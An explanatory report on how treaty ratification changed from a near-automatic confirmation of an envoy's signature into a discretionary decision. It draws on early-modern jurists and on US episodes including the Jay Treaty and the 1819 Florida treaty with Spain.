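# How treaty ratification became a discretionary check on negotiators' signatures

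## How a treaty is signed and then ratified

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. A government's representative usually negotiates and signs the text, but many treaties do not bind the government until it ratifies them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the main modern rules, defines ratification as the international act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound (English text in Overheid.nl, *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht*, 1969).

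A company (the principal) that authorises a buyer (its agent) to purchase a warehouse cannot ordinarily disown the contract because it has changed its mind. Until the late eighteenth century, most writers on the law of nations held rulers to a similar standard when their envoys had authority to sign a treaty. By 1914, lawyers widely treated ratification as a second decision that could go either way. A government may refuse to ratify what its envoy had authority to sign partly because the procedure divides treaty-making into steps with different legal effects.

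### From full powers to the exchange of ratifications

Suppose two coastal states, Maren and Tolva, want to end a quarrel over fishing. Maren would open a bay to Tolva's boats, and Tolva would cut its duty on Maren's wine.

Maren's envoy needs both full powers and instructions, and much of the later argument about ratification depends on the difference between them. Full powers are a document that authorises him to negotiate or sign, and he shows it to the other side. The template in the United Nations' *Model Instrument of Full Powers* is a single sentence in which a head of state, head of government or foreign minister authorises a named person to sign a named treaty. The issuing government must choose between two phrases, "subject to ratification" and "without reservation as to ratification". An envoy who holds such a document is called a plenipotentiary. Heads of state, heads of government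 and foreign ministers don't need full powers, because their office gives them the authority.

Instructions are the government's orders to its own envoy, and they are usually secret. Maren's cabinet might tell its envoy to admit no more than 40 boats. His full powers would not mention that limit, so Tolva's negotiator could not learn it by reading them. Under the U.S. State Department's *Guidelines for Concluding International Agreements* (2025), a full power never gives its holder final authorisation to sign; that comes in a separate written instruction. At this stage neither state has any obligation under the planned treaty, and Maren can change its envoy's orders or call him home.

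Negotiating a treaty has little legal effect. In a 1962 report published by the United Nations, Sir Humphrey Waldock, the British jurist then preparing draft rules on treaties, proposed stating explicitly that a state which helps draw up a text has no duty to sign or ratify it. A state can still walk out of the talks, whatever the political consequences. Both sides must agree on the text of a two-party treaty. American negotiators must send each proposed change back to Washington and wait for a reply, so they have less freedom than the title of plenipotentiary might suggest.

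Once the negotiators have wording that both can accept, they may initial it. Initialling authenticates the text, which means that the wording is final and neither state can alter a clause alone. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 text behind the Vienna Convention, gives the practical reason: states need to know exactly what a treaty contains before they decide whether to join it. An envoy may also initial because he has authority to negotiate but not yet to sign. Sometimes, Waldock noted, he has no instructions at all and feels that he ought to do something with the text. Initials do not commit a state to the treaty's contents, and Maren remains free not to sign, unless both sides have agreed to count the initials as a signature. The Commission allowed for that possibility after governments pointed out that a prime minister or foreign minister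 who initials a text often means to sign it.

In New Zealand, Cabinet approves a treaty's final text and its signature, and normally approves ratification at the same time, provided that Parliament examines the treaty first, according to the *International Treaty Making Guide* (2026) from the foreign ministry, MFAT. A gap between signature and ratification therefore does not necessarily mean that ministers are undecided.

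At the signing, the plenipotentiaries exchange their full powers or show them to each other, and sign two originals, one for each government. Maren and Tolva's treaty states that it requires ratification, so the signatures do not yet oblige Maren to open the bay or Tolva to cut the wine duty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that signature expresses a state's willingness to continue and entitles it to ratify. Signature also starts an interim obligation not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, which lasts until the treaty enters into force or the state makes clear that it will not become a party. Maren would probably breach this obligation if it sold a third country's fleet the right to empty the bay, but Tolva could keep collecting the old wine duty in the meantime without breaching it.

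A government that has signed a treaty can still decline to ratify it, but lawyers have disagreed over whether it must at least consider ratification. Hersch Lauterpacht, an earlier rapporteur on treaties for the International Law Commission, thought that a signatory had to put the treaty before its constitutional authorities. Humphrey Waldock, who later held the same post, replied that governments had signed many treaties and never submitted them, without any suggestion of a breach. He proposed a weaker duty to examine the question in good faith, and admitted that even this was "tenuous and imperfect".

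This applies only to treaties that need ratification, and many do not. With a "definitive signature", the state consents to the treaty by signing it, and according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), most two-party treaties on routine, less political matters come into force that way. According to figures that Waldock took from Lauterpacht, half of the treaties registered with the League of Nations entered into force by ratification, compared with a quarter of those registered with the United Nations between 1946 and 1951.

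Treaties rarely fail to say whether they need ratification, but those that do raise an awkward question. Lauterpacht leaned towards presuming that ratification was necessary. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who followed him as rapporteur, took the opposite view, reasoning that states write in a ratification clause whenever they want one. The International Law Commission concluded that the choice made little practical difference and dropped the presumption. Under Article 14 of the Vienna Convention, the answer now depends on what the states intended, which they may show in the treaty or by some other agreement. One state may also reserve ratification for itself by signing subject to ratification, by saying so in its envoy's full powers, or by telling the other side during the talks. Maren could therefore commit itself by signature while Tolva remained free to decide later whether to ratify.

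After signature, the treaty may need parliamentary approval. If Maren's constitution requires a vote and the legislators reject the treaty, the government lacks the domestic authority to ratify it. Even if they approve it, Tolva still has no right to the bay, because the vote takes place under Maren's own law and is not a promise to Tolva. Approval procedures vary widely between countries. The United States ratifies treaties with the Senate's advice and consent. Because nobody can foresee how long the Senate will take, the U.S. State Department prefers a clause calling for the exchange of ratifications "as soon as possible" to one with a deadline. In New Zealand, the executive alone has power to conclude treaties. A select committee gets 15 sitting days to report on a major treaty, and Parliament passes any legislation the treaty requires before the government ratifies, so that the country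 is not in breach from the first day.

Maren's head of state can now sign an instrument of ratification. In the United Nations template for this document, the government declares that it has considered the treaty, ratifies it and undertakes to perform it faithfully. Signing the instrument does not complete ratification. Under Article 16 of the Vienna Convention, unless the treaty provides otherwise, consent takes effect when the states exchange their instruments, or on deposit or notification if they have chosen one of those methods. Maren could therefore delay its consent by holding back the signed instrument.

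Representatives of the two states exchange ratifications at a small ceremony. Each hands over his own state's instrument, receives the other's, and signs a record of the exchange. Before the exchange, an American diplomat must be satisfied that the foreign ratification is unqualified, or carries only reservations and understandings that both governments have accepted. This check is needed because a government sometimes offers to ratify only if the signed text changes. The other side may refuse such a conditional ratification, and then there is no treaty.

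Once Maren and Tolva have exchanged unqualified instruments of ratification, both have consented to be bound by their treaty. It enters into force that day or after whatever interval it specifies. Each state must then perform it in good faith, and ordinarily neither can use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. If Maren later changes its mind, it can leave only as the treaty or the general law of treaties allows.

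### Three acts that share a name

International lawyers would say that a state ratifies a treaty when its government exchanges or deposits the instrument of ratification. This may happen weeks after the senate vote that newspapers call ratification. The International Law Commission described the vote and the international act as "entirely separate procedural acts carried out on two different planes". A government may need the vote before it has constitutional authority to ratify, but the other state can rely only on the international act. This report calls the vote "parliamentary approval" and the international act "ratification".

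In private law, ratification has a third meaning. If a shop assistant with no power to buy vehicles orders a van in the shop's name, the owner may repudiate the order or adopt it and so become bound by it. Lawyers call this adoption ratification, and its purpose is to supply the authority the agent lacked when acting.

Treaty law has an equivalent, which the Vienna Convention calls confirmation. Under Article 8, an act by someone without authority to represent the state has no legal effect unless the state afterwards confirms it. The International Law Commission thought that a state could also confirm an act implicitly, for instance by invoking the treaty as if it were valid. Its commentary mentions a delegate who signed for both Norway and Sweden when he apparently had authority only from Norway. It also cites Persia's attempt, before the Council of the League of Nations, to disown the 1847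 Treaty of Erzerum. Persia argued that its representative had exceeded his authority by accepting an explanatory note when he exchanged ratifications.

The private-law meaning of ratification is misleading when applied to an ordinary modern treaty. Maren's envoy had full powers and obeyed his instructions, so there is no missing authority to supply. In private law, a contract made by an agent acting within his authority usually binds the principal, and refusing to perform it is a breach. By that reasoning, Maren would break its word if it declined to ratify, which is roughly what the older writers concluded. The timing also differs, because a shop owner who ratifies the order is ordinarily bound retroactively from the day the assistant placed it, whereas Maren's consent to the treaty begins with the exchange.

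A trade union is a closer comparison. Its negotiators are authorized to reach a settlement with the employer, and they sign it on the understanding that the members will vote on it. If the members reject it, nobody accuses the negotiators of acting without authority, because the union had reserved the final decision from the start.

The Norwegian and Swedish case shows why the meanings are easy to confuse. That treaty was subject to ratification and was later ratified, so a single act could both correct the defect in the signature and express consent to the treaty.

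### Certifying the envoy or judging the treaty

Ratification has moved between two models over its history. In the certification model, ratification confirms that the envoy had authority. As Waldock described the older practice, once the envoys had drawn up a treaty, the sovereign verified the full powers he had given his own representative and was obliged to ratify if they were in order. His opinion of the treaty did not matter, at least in law, because he had committed himself when he sent the envoy.

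In the fresh-judgment model, the state examines the treaty itself and decides whether to accept it, however broad its envoy's full powers were. Waldock called this discretion an undisputed rule of modern law, with an exception where the state has expressly undertaken to ratify, as some peace treaties have required. Fitzmaurice commented that a treaty with such a clause really binds on signature and that the later ratification is a political act. Lauterpacht thought that signatories often had a strong moral obligation to ratify, but neither his view nor Fitzmaurice's restores a general legal duty to do so.

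An election between signature and ratification shows how the two models differ. Maren's envoy has agreed to admit 40 boats, as his instructions allowed, and then a government that campaigned against opening the bay at all comes to power. The new government must ratify the treaty under the certification model, but under the fresh-judgment model it may refuse without finding fault with anyone.

If the envoy had instead signed for 60 boats, then under the certification model Maren would have to show that he lacked authority in order to refuse ratification. That might mean producing secret orders that Tolva never saw, and early modern writers disagreed about how far such orders should count against the other side. If ratification is a fresh judgment, Maren can decline without revealing its instructions.

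Waldock dated the change to discretionary ratification to the nineteenth century and credited it to France and the United States, which used ratification to bring the executive's treaty-making under parliamentary control. When the International Law Commission reworked his account in 1966, it kept the date and the explanation but no longer named the two countries. Neither version cites a case to support the date or the cause. Both are short summaries that lawyers wrote to introduce a draft rule, and a change this large may well have had other causes, or have begun in practice before textbooks described it.

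The wording of full powers changed more slowly than the law. Many common forms still contained what seemed to be a promise of ratification, which Waldock dismissed as "empty relics" from a time when ratification had a different function. Newer forms can state the limit on a negotiator's authority explicitly. The U.S. State Department has said that American full powers include a statement that signature is subject to the Senate's advice and consent or to other approval by the President. A foreign negotiator who reads that statement knows before anyone signs that the American envoy can sign the treaty but cannot make it final.

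## Why rulers were expected to ratify, 1600–1790

The promise of ratification, which Waldock dismissed as a relic, was borrowed from private law. A merchant who appointed an agent promised in advance to honor the agent's bargains, and rulers came to make the same promise about their envoys.

### The argument from the mandate

A mandate is a commission to act on someone else's behalf. Medieval lawyers also called it a procuration, and Fedele (2020), in *Between private and public law*, describes how it changed ambassadors' work. Until well into the twelfth century, an envoy usually carried only a letter of credence, in which his ruler asked the host to believe what he said. The letter gave no assurance that the ruler would honour a bargain, so the host had to judge from the envoy's rank and connections whether to trust him. A mandate gave that assurance, because in it the sender promised to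 uphold whatever the agent did. When the emperor Frederick Barbarossa gave three envoys full powers to make peace with the rebellious Lombard cities in 1183, he undertook to accept whatever they accepted and to carry out whatever they promised or swore.

Bartolus de Sassoferrato, a fourteenth-century jurist, distinguished a document asking someone to trust what a messenger says from one giving the messenger power to make a contract. He was commenting on a Roman text about a man who had guaranteed his brother's loan by letter. By the 1480s, writers on diplomacy were applying his distinction to ambassadors.

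The argument for a duty to ratify is that a ruler who rejects a treaty his envoy was authorised to sign breaks his own promise. The ruler chooses to negotiate through an envoy and issues him full powers, a document in which the ruler specifies what business the envoy may conclude and promises to stand by the result. The other side relies on that document when it makes concessions. In law, an authorised agent's act counts as the act of the person who appointed him, so the envoy's signature commits the ruler if the terms fall within the envoy's authority.

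The Italian jurist Alberico Gentili defended this rule on practical grounds in 1598, asking how anyone could rely on a mandate if rulers could disown what their authorised envoys had agreed. In 1680–1681 the Dutch diplomat Abraham de Wicquefort published what Fedele considers the most important treatise of its time on the ambassador. He wrote that an ambassador's powers are "what a Letter of Attorney is in reference to a private Person".

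A ruler who wanted to keep the final decision could give his envoy less authority. In the late thirteenth century, some of Siena's ambassadors also held the title of syndic, which let them negotiate and conclude agreements that committed the city directly. Its ordinary ambassadors could either negotiate an agreement without concluding it or conclude one only if the other side accepted Siena's proposal in full. Dutch and Swiss deputies who had to refer proposals home worked under a similar limit. Under the mandate theory, a ruler who granted full powers had given up that protection.

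Ratification therefore added little, since an envoy with full powers already had the necessary authority. Donald Queller, a historian of medieval diplomacy whom Fedele cites, found few ratifications in the surviving documents compared with the number of agreements that plenipotentiaries had negotiated. Some ratifications may have been lost, so the count is only suggestive. He thought that rulers sometimes ratified for publicity or solemnity when the law did not require it. Ratification could also have a practical use, because the ruler normally swore an oath that brought the treaty under the jurisdiction of the church courts.

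### Whether a signature was enough

Two different rules can follow from the mandate theory, and writers who agreed that a ruler could not simply change his mind did not all agree on which was right. Under the first, the envoys' signatures alone complete the treaty, so in the fishing treaty between Maren and Tolva, Tolva's boats may enter the bay at once and ratification is a formality. Under the second, the signatures only oblige each ruler to ratify, so the boats have to wait, although Maren would break faith by withholding its ratification.

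Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist who published *On the Law of War and Peace* in 1625, held that an agent's act binds the person who appointed him. *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties* (1919) interprets him as treating ratification as a formality that did not affect a treaty's validity. According to the same work, Samuel von Pufendorf, who held the first university chair in the law of nature and of nations, was equally strict and considered a treaty valid from signature and ratification superfluous.

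Wicquefort denied that ratification was an essential part of a treaty, and he thought that a treaty could stand without it if it were certain that nobody would disavow the treaty. He also accepted that a state might usefully ask for ratification as proof of the other side's good faith, and he wrote that the law of nations obliges a prince to ratify what his minister has done under his powers. Wicquefort probably thought of ratification as evidence, a document the ruler owed the other side to confirm a treaty that was already valid. That would explain why he insisted on a duty to ratify even though ratification changed nothing.

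In 1789 the German jurist Georg Friedrich von Martens still agreed with Pufendorf that, in principle, whatever an agent stipulates in conformity with his full powers ought to bind the state "from the moment of signing, without even waiting for the ratification". In the passage that Fedele quotes, however, Martens added that states by then no longer treated public conventions as obligatory until the ruler had ratified them. They had adopted this custom so as "not to expose a state to the errors of a single person".

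Szymański's *Instytucja ratyfikacji umów międzynarodowych i konsekwencje zmiany jej charakteru prawnego* (2012) describes the usual position in the seventeenth century and most of the eighteenth as a middle one, in which a signed treaty created obligations but was not perfectly binding until the ruler ratified it. The ruler's duty was to publicly acknowledge an obligation his envoy had already created. This fits Wicquefort's account well and explains how lawyers could describe ratification as both compulsory and unimportant.

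### When the envoy had disobeyed secret orders

According to Szymański, lawyers generally accepted a refusal to ratify only if the envoy had exceeded his instructions. This exception follows from the mandate theory, because an agent who exceeds his authority does not ordinarily bind his principal. But the other side had seen only the envoy's full powers, and writers disagreed about whether these or his secret instructions set the limits of his authority.

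An episode from 1503, when France and Spain were at war in the Kingdom of Naples, was often debated. Ferdinand of Aragon and Isabella of Castile gave full powers to their son-in-law, the archduke Philip, who concluded a peace with Louis XII of France. Louis and Philip at once ordered the commanders in Naples to stop fighting until the Spanish ratification arrived. Ferdinand and Isabella ignored the request to ratify for several months and then refused it. They said that Philip's full powers were very broad, but that his instructions were limited and he should have obeyed them. Philip denied that he had exceeded either document, and Louis expelled the two Spanish ambassadors who had come to his court.

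Gentili thought the refusal to ratify unworthy of a prince, who ought to speak once and keep to what he had written. "But these Catholics have two pens, and two tongues", he complained. Grotius reached the same conclusion by distinguishing two acts of will. In the full powers, a ruler publicly promises to accept as valid whatever the envoy does in a certain kind of business. In the instructions, he makes the envoy promise to follow particular orders, which nobody else knows. An envoy who breaks those orders wrongs his ruler, but the ruler's public promise still binds him.

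Grotius wrote that an agent who disobeys secret instructions still binds his principal, as long as the agent stays within his public function. Elsewhere he applied this rule explicitly to ambassadors who negotiate for kings. *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties* wrongly states that Grotius released the ruler when an envoy had gone beyond secret instructions.

Cornelius van Bynkershoek, president of the highest court in Holland and Zealand, made the main objection to Grotius in *Quaestionum Juris Publici Libri Duo* (1737, translated 1930). He agreed that an ambassador was only his prince's agent but disagreed about what the prince had authorised. Full powers followed a standing formula and usually only conferred authority to act, so he judged an envoy's authority by the instructions as well. A prince is bound only by his own consent, and he has not consented to terms he told his envoy to refuse.

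Bynkershoek argued that general full powers contain an unspoken exception for an ambassador's private orders, because everyone who deals with an ambassador knows that he has them. This was his answer to the objection that a hidden limit should not count against someone who could not have known of it, though he conceded that in ordinary agency law a principal has to make such a limit public. He found a hint of the exception in the habit of describing the envoy in his commission as upright and trustworthy, which he took to mean an envoy who follows his instructions. He agreed with Grotius that if the full powers themselves set out the terms in detail, they bound the prince even if secret orders contradicted them, but he thought this seldom happened.

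Sweden and the Dutch Republic had disputed the same question in 1667. A Swedish ambassador accepted an indemnity of 140,000 imperials from the States-General, the Dutch federal assembly. In return he acknowledged that Sweden's claims were satisfied and gave up its claim to certain places in Guinea, along with the right to navigate those waters. Later that year other Swedish envoys refused to recognise the agreement, saying their predecessor had not followed the king's secret instructions. The States-General answered, much as Grotius would have, that it had dealt with an envoy who held general powers and had no duty to find out his secret instructions, and that the king could proceed against him if he had abused his authority.

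Bynkershoek thought equity favoured the king, because he had never ratified the agreement. The Dutch nevertheless won under a specific provision of the two powers' treaty of 28 July 1667, so the outcome does not show which general rule governments accepted.

Each answer put one party at risk. Under Grotius's rule, a king could lose a province through one envoy's mistake or corruption, even if he had expressly told the envoy to keep it. Under the rule Bynkershoek preferred, a king who regretted a treaty could claim that his envoy had disobeyed orders the other side had never seen. Even Philip and his parents-in-law, who presumably all knew what his instructions contained, could not agree on whether he had obeyed them. Both dangers largely disappear if nobody acts on a treaty until the rulers have confirmed it. Bynkershoek thought nations were right to require ratification because an envoy's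 public powers rarely cover particulars and he keeps his private orders "in his strong box".

### Promises to ratify

Rulers of the period commonly promised, in the full powers they issued to their negotiators, to ratify whatever the negotiators agreed. Szymański cites examples that Queen Anne issued for a treaty with the Dutch in 1703 and the king of Sardinia issued at Turin in 1720. The parties usually made the full powers part of the treaty. Britain, France and Spain did so in the peace signed at Paris on 10 February 1763, so that anyone who read the terms could also read each ruler's promise to stand by them.

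Envoys sometimes promised that their rulers would ratify. England, the Dutch Republic and Portugal signed a defensive alliance at Lisbon on 16 May 1703, and in Article 20 their plenipotentiaries promised that their sovereigns would ratify it in due form. A commercial treaty signed at Lisbon contained a similar promise in its third article. Szymański describes the envoys as personally guaranteeing ratification on their honour. An envoy whose ruler then refused would have promised something he could not deliver.

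These clauses are good evidence that rulers were supposed to ratify, but they fit poorly with Pufendorf's view that ratification was superfluous. If the Lisbon signatures had completed the alliance, the envoys would have had no obvious reason to promise a further step. Bynkershoek argued against the mandate theory on similar evidence, saying that frequent promises of ratification proved that an envoy's act had no practical force without it. Wicquefort could have replied that ratification only confirmed an agreement already in force, as a receipt confirms a completed sale. The wording does not settle which of them was right, but on either reading the rulers had promised to confirm the terms and had not reserved a right to reconsider.

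Ratification could follow signature quickly. Spain and Portugal signed a treaty at Madrid on 13 January 1750 to settle the boundaries between their territories. Spain ratified it on 15 January and Portugal on 26 January. Szymański concludes from comparisons of such dates that ratification came almost automatically after signature.

Spain's two days would have been very little time to examine a boundary settlement from scratch, but its government had negotiated in its own capital and could have examined the terms before its envoy signed, as modern cabinets often do. Portugal's longer interval may largely reflect the journey to Lisbon. The dates show that neither government hesitated over this treaty, but they do not show that either would have been unable to refuse it.

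### The objection from custom

Bynkershoek's argument about secret instructions would have excused a ruler only when his envoy had disobeyed. But he also argued that even an obedient envoy's acts under general powers had no practical force until his prince ratified them. He based this on usage, because he thought the most important part of the law of nations is custom, which changes.

Bynkershoek drew a contrast from Roman history. When the Senate told Scipio to make peace with Carthage on whatever terms seemed best to him, nobody needed to confirm the result, but the Senate and people did confirm treaties that consuls had made without instructions. In his own day, Bynkershoek wrote, it had become a nearly universal custom not to consider a treaty valid until the princes on both sides had confirmed it. Grotius and Gentili might have described the law of their own time correctly, but a lawyer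 writing in 1737 had to describe current practice. He even found some support in Wicquefort, who had admitted that the fullest powers always bear some relation to secret orders, and that rulers often change those orders as events develop.

Bynkershoek held that an upright prince has a duty to approve a treaty when his envoy has strictly followed orders. A prince who refuses in those circumstances "stands guilty of breach of faith" and exposes his envoy to scorn. Szymański therefore overstates Bynkershoek's position by presenting it as a complete rejection of the mandate theory. Bynkershoek's innovation was to separate the force of the treaty from the duty of the ruler. The other side could not demand performance before ratification, but it could complain if ratification never came.

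Emer de Vattel, the Swiss jurist who published *The Law of Nations* in 1758, reached a similar position for another reason. He began with the ordinary rule that an agent who keeps to his commission and instructions binds his principal. But a merchant who disowns his agent's contract has to answer in court, and no court can compel a sovereign to keep his engagements. Vattel explained that states therefore wanted the sovereign's own word, and had made it usual not to regard a treaty as final until the sovereigns themselves had approved and ratified it.

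Vattel required "cogent and substantial reasons" before a sovereign could justifiably refuse to ratify what his plenipotentiary had done, a test that John Quincy Adams would later use against Spain. The test was demanding in principle, but in practice the refusing sovereign would state his own reasons, and no court could rule on whether they were good enough. The lack of a court was also why Vattel thought ratification useful.

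Szymański thinks Bynkershoek's writing had little significance at the time, because states still behaved as Grotius and Wicquefort said they should. That may be true of the duty to ratify, but it is harder to accept for the custom that made ratification necessary, since Vattel reported that custom in 1758 and Martens did in 1789. Martens called it recent, although Bynkershoek had described it in 1737 as nearly universal.

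### How often rulers refused

Rulers refused to ratify often enough for Wicquefort to discuss the refusals at length and rebuke the princes responsible. Bynkershoek read his examples but declined to judge them individually, because they depended on facts that he did not know and suspected Wicquefort did not know either. *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties* reports that Grotius approved of an older practice of taking hostages to secure ratification. This practice would have been unnecessary if ratification had been certain.

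The evidence for automatic ratification is also biased. Szymański takes the Madrid dates and many of the promises from Martens's printed collection of treaties. Such a collection is more likely to include treaties that took effect than treaties a ruler refused to ratify, so it would make refusal look rarer than it was. Estimating how often rulers ratified would require also counting the treaties that failed after signature.

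The excuses rulers gave for refusing to ratify are more informative than the number of refusals. Ferdinand and Isabella blamed Philip for disobeying his instructions, and in 1667 the king of Sweden's envoys made the same complaint about their predecessor. Neither government claimed it was free to decline a treaty its envoy had properly signed. Either complaint may have been false, but a ruler who believed he could refuse for any reason would have had less need to make it. The duty to ratify seems to have shaped the reasons rulers could give in public, even when it did not make them ratify.

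Florence had given a different kind of excuse in 1460. The year before, at Mantua, its ambassadors had promised that the city would contribute to a crusade, acting on a mandate from the priors (the city's governing magistrates) and a group of other citizens. When Pope Pius II asked for the contribution, the Florentines replied that the pledge needed the approval of the city's Great Council, which rarely refused to ratify such promises but would certainly refuse this one. They did not accuse their ambassadors of exceeding the mandate. Pius called it a disgrace to send ambassadors with a mandate that had no authority, and Gentili agreed more than a century later. But Pius settled for whatever the Florentines would give.

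## The United States Senate and the king of Spain, 1794–1824

Florence told Pope Pius about its Great Council only after its ambassadors had pledged the money, but the United States set out its approval process in a published constitution. The President makes treaties "by and with the advice and consent of the Senate", provided that two-thirds of the senators present agree. Any government that signed with an American envoy therefore knew that the Senate, which had taken no part in the talks, would vote on the text before the President could ratify it. A minority of more than a third could block ratification, as one later did with the Treaty of Versailles.

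The Constitution does not state whether senators must approve a treaty that an envoy has signed within his instructions, and at first they acted as if they must. *The Senate and Treaties, 1789-1817* (Hayden, 1920) describes the first treaty they approved, a consular convention that Thomas Jefferson had signed with France in 1788. The Senate asked John Jay, still in charge of foreign affairs, how far the country had committed itself to ratify. Jay replied that the convention would prove "more inconvenient than beneficial" but that ratification was indispensable. Congress had agreed to the original scheme for it in 1782, and had later promised to ratify a version that followed the scheme and lasted no more than twelve years. Jefferson had obtained such a version, and the Senate consented unanimously. Despite Jay's low opinion of the convention, the senators judged it by the government's earlier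 orders and promises, as the certification model required.

The Senate could commit itself to approving a treaty that followed the envoy's instructions only if it had a say in those instructions. President Washington sometimes consulted the Senate before negotiations, and before a treaty with the Cherokees it promised to approve whatever the negotiators concluded within instructions it had accepted. He dropped this practice for the 1794 negotiation with Britain.

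### The Jay Treaty

By March 1794 Britain had captured more than 200 American merchant ships in the West Indies, and the two countries were close to war. A few senators from the Federalist party, which supported Washington's government, urged him to send a special envoy to London. He chose Jay, by then Chief Justice. Rufus King, one of these senators, noted in his diary how difficult it would be to get particular instructions through the Senate. He thought the President alone should issue them, and the Senate should approve or reject the treaty afterwards. When other senators moved to ask Washington what business he would give the envoy, the Federalists voted the motion down.

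Hayden thinks this precedent weakened the Senate by ending its formal influence over a treaty's terms before signature. But it also left senators freer after signature. In 1789 Jay could tell them that their government had promised to ratify, whereas in 1795 the Senate had neither approved instructions for Jay's own treaty nor promised to ratify it.

Jay signed the treaty on 19 November 1794, and the Senate met in special session the following June to debate it in secret. Its weak point was Article 12, which opened the British West Indies to American ships but restricted what those ships could export. Alexander Hamilton, the former Treasury Secretary, disliked the commercial terms and preferred conditional to unqualified ratification. The treaty's supporters then proposed that the Senate consent on condition that a new article suspend the part of Article 12 on the West Indian trade. They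 also asked the President to negotiate further on that trade.

Aaron Burr, who opposed the treaty, moved to postpone it and have Washington renegotiate ten articles. His demands included payment for the enslaved people whom the British had carried away at the end of the War of Independence. Hayden suggests that Britain was about as likely to give up Canada as to agree to all this. The Senate rejected Burr's motion by 20 votes to 10, and on 24 June it approved the conditional ratification by the same vote. That was exactly two-thirds, so the treaty would have failed if one supporter had voted against it.

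Washington now had to decide whether the new article must go back to the Senate once Britain had agreed to it. His cabinet thought this was unnecessary. Edmund Randolph, the Secretary of State, reasoned that the President completes a ratification and is responsible for following the Senate's advice accurately, and that anything he ratified without that advice would not become the law of the land. Washington accepted this and did not send the article back, avoiding a second vote that the treaty might well have lost.

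In October 1795 the American chargé d'affaires in London, W. A. Deas, offered the conditional ratification to Lord Grenville, the foreign secretary. Grenville told him unofficially that he expected no difficulty but had to consult the king. They exchanged ratifications within days, and Grenville said the king had been pleased to give his assent.

Britain probably accepted because it lost little by the change. The suspended clause was a British concession to American shipping. Suspending it let Britain keep its West Indian trade closed, and Britain gave up only the export restrictions it had attached to opening that trade. The rest of the treaty stood as Jay had signed it, and a refusal would have revived a quarrel that had nearly led to war. If the Senate had adopted Burr's list, Grenville would have faced demands on almost everything Jay had conceded.

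### The boundary convention that Britain refused

Eight years later the Senate changed another British treaty, and this time Britain refused the new text. On 12 May 1803 Rufus King, now the American minister in London, signed a convention with Lord Hawkesbury on the northern boundaries of the United States. The peace treaty of 1783 had run the boundary due west from the Lake of the Woods to the Mississippi, but that line would never meet the river. Article 5 of the new convention replaced it with the shortest line from the lake to the river's nearest source.

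Twelve days before King signed, American envoys in Paris had agreed to buy Louisiana from France. Senators feared that Article 5 might give Britain land that the United States had just bought. John Quincy Adams, then a senator from Massachusetts, sat on the committee that examined the question. It found that King had drafted the convention before he knew of the purchase, but it could not tell where Louisiana's northern boundary was. Adams voted to keep Article 5. In February 1804 the Senate struck it out by 22 votes to 9 and unanimously approved the rest.

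James Monroe, King's successor, had to present the shortened convention to Lord Harrowby, who had replaced Hawkesbury. By Monroe's account, Harrowby called the practice of ratifying treaties with exceptions "new, unauthorized and not to be sanctioned". Monroe answered that Britain had accepted it in the Jay Treaty, and that a treaty was not obligatory until ratified anyway. Harrowby replied that the doctrine was not so clear, and implied that a failure to ratify seriously injured the other party. That November the British government told its minister in Washington that it could never accept the ratification of only selected parts of a convention signed by a minister with full powers. Charles James Fox, who took over the foreign office in 1806, was more courteous, but he did not ratify the convention either, and the boundary remained unsettled.

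Hayden calls this the only time a government refused a treaty simply because it objected in principle to the American practice. He also suspects that Britain had come to regret the boundary and was glad of an excuse. The two explanations do not fit together well, and the second seems more likely to have mattered, since Britain had accepted the same practice without complaint in 1795. Harrowby's other remark to Monroe suggests a further motive. He accused the Americans of discovering that they had ceded territory they wanted to keep, which implies that he thought the deleted article had favoured Britain.

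### Florida: a treaty signed in a day and ratified in two years

By 1819 Adams, now President Monroe's Secretary of State, had spent more than a year negotiating with Luis de Onís, the Spanish minister in Washington, over territory and old claims. Under their treaty Spain would cede the Floridas, and the two countries would fix a boundary from the Gulf of Mexico to the Pacific. The United States would pay its own citizens' claims against Spain, up to five million dollars.

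On 22 February 1819 Adams and Onís exchanged their original full powers and signed the treaty. Adams thought it correct to exchange originals, although at Ghent, where he had helped to make peace with Britain, the envoys had shown their originals and exchanged only copies. The editorial notes to the *Treaty of Amity, Settlement, and Limits* reproduce both men's powers. Adams's power authorised him to conclude a treaty for the President to ratify with the Senate's advice and consent, "if such advice and consent be given". In Onís's power, issued in 1816, King Ferdinand VII promised "on the faith and word of a King" to approve, ratify and fulfil whatever Onís signed.

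Monroe sent the treaty to the Senate the same day. The Senate approved it on 24 February, and Monroe ratified it on the 25th. Article 16 gave the two governments six months, until 22 August, to exchange ratifications.

Trouble began with Article 8, which nullified all royal grants of Florida land made since 24 January 1818. Adams meant it to cancel three enormous grants to favourites of the Spanish court, the Duke of Alagón, the Count of Puñonrostro and Pedro de Vargas. The grants covered nearly all the land in the Floridas that Spain had not already granted, and the United States expected to pay its claimants from land sales there. About two weeks after the signing, Henry Clay, the Speaker of the House, warned Monroe that the grants were older than the cut-off. Clay had the date wrong, but when Adams checked his papers, he found that he had mistaken a later order putting Puñonrostro in possession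 of the land for the grant itself, which dated from December 1817. In his diary he blamed his "own heedlessness".

Onís confirmed in writing that he had believed Article 8 covered the grants. He added that if he had known that any of them were earlier, he would have insisted that the United States recognise them. Adams drafted a declaration that all three were void and gave it to John Forsyth, the new minister to Spain, to deliver when he exchanged ratifications. Forsyth was to complete the exchange even if Spain objected.

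Forsyth reached Madrid in May and said he was ready to exchange ratifications. In June the Spanish government replied that the king had to examine such an important treaty with great caution. In August it said that the king wanted explanations first and would send someone to Washington for them. Forsyth made matters worse by writing of "perfidy" and "bad faith" while two months of the agreed period remained, and the Spanish government sent back one of his later notes as an insult to the king. The deadline passed without an exchange.

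The main obstacle was the revolt of Spain's South American colonies, though the three courtiers did have influence in Madrid. Guillaume Hyde de Neuville, the French minister in Washington, told Adams in November that the grants would cause no real difficulty. Ferdinand had come to believe that if he ratified, the United States would recognise the rebels the next day and side with them. Onís had tried hard during the negotiations to get a promise against this, but had signed without one. By withholding ratification, the king could ask for that promise again.

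Ferdinand's new envoy, General Francisco Dionisio Vives, arrived in April 1820 to ask the United States to suppress the privateers that sailed from its ports against Spanish shipping, to guarantee Spain's North American possessions, and to form no relations with the rebel governments. He carried a new full power, in which Ferdinand again promised on the faith and word of a king to ratify whatever his envoy signed. But he brought no ratification and had no authority to exchange one.

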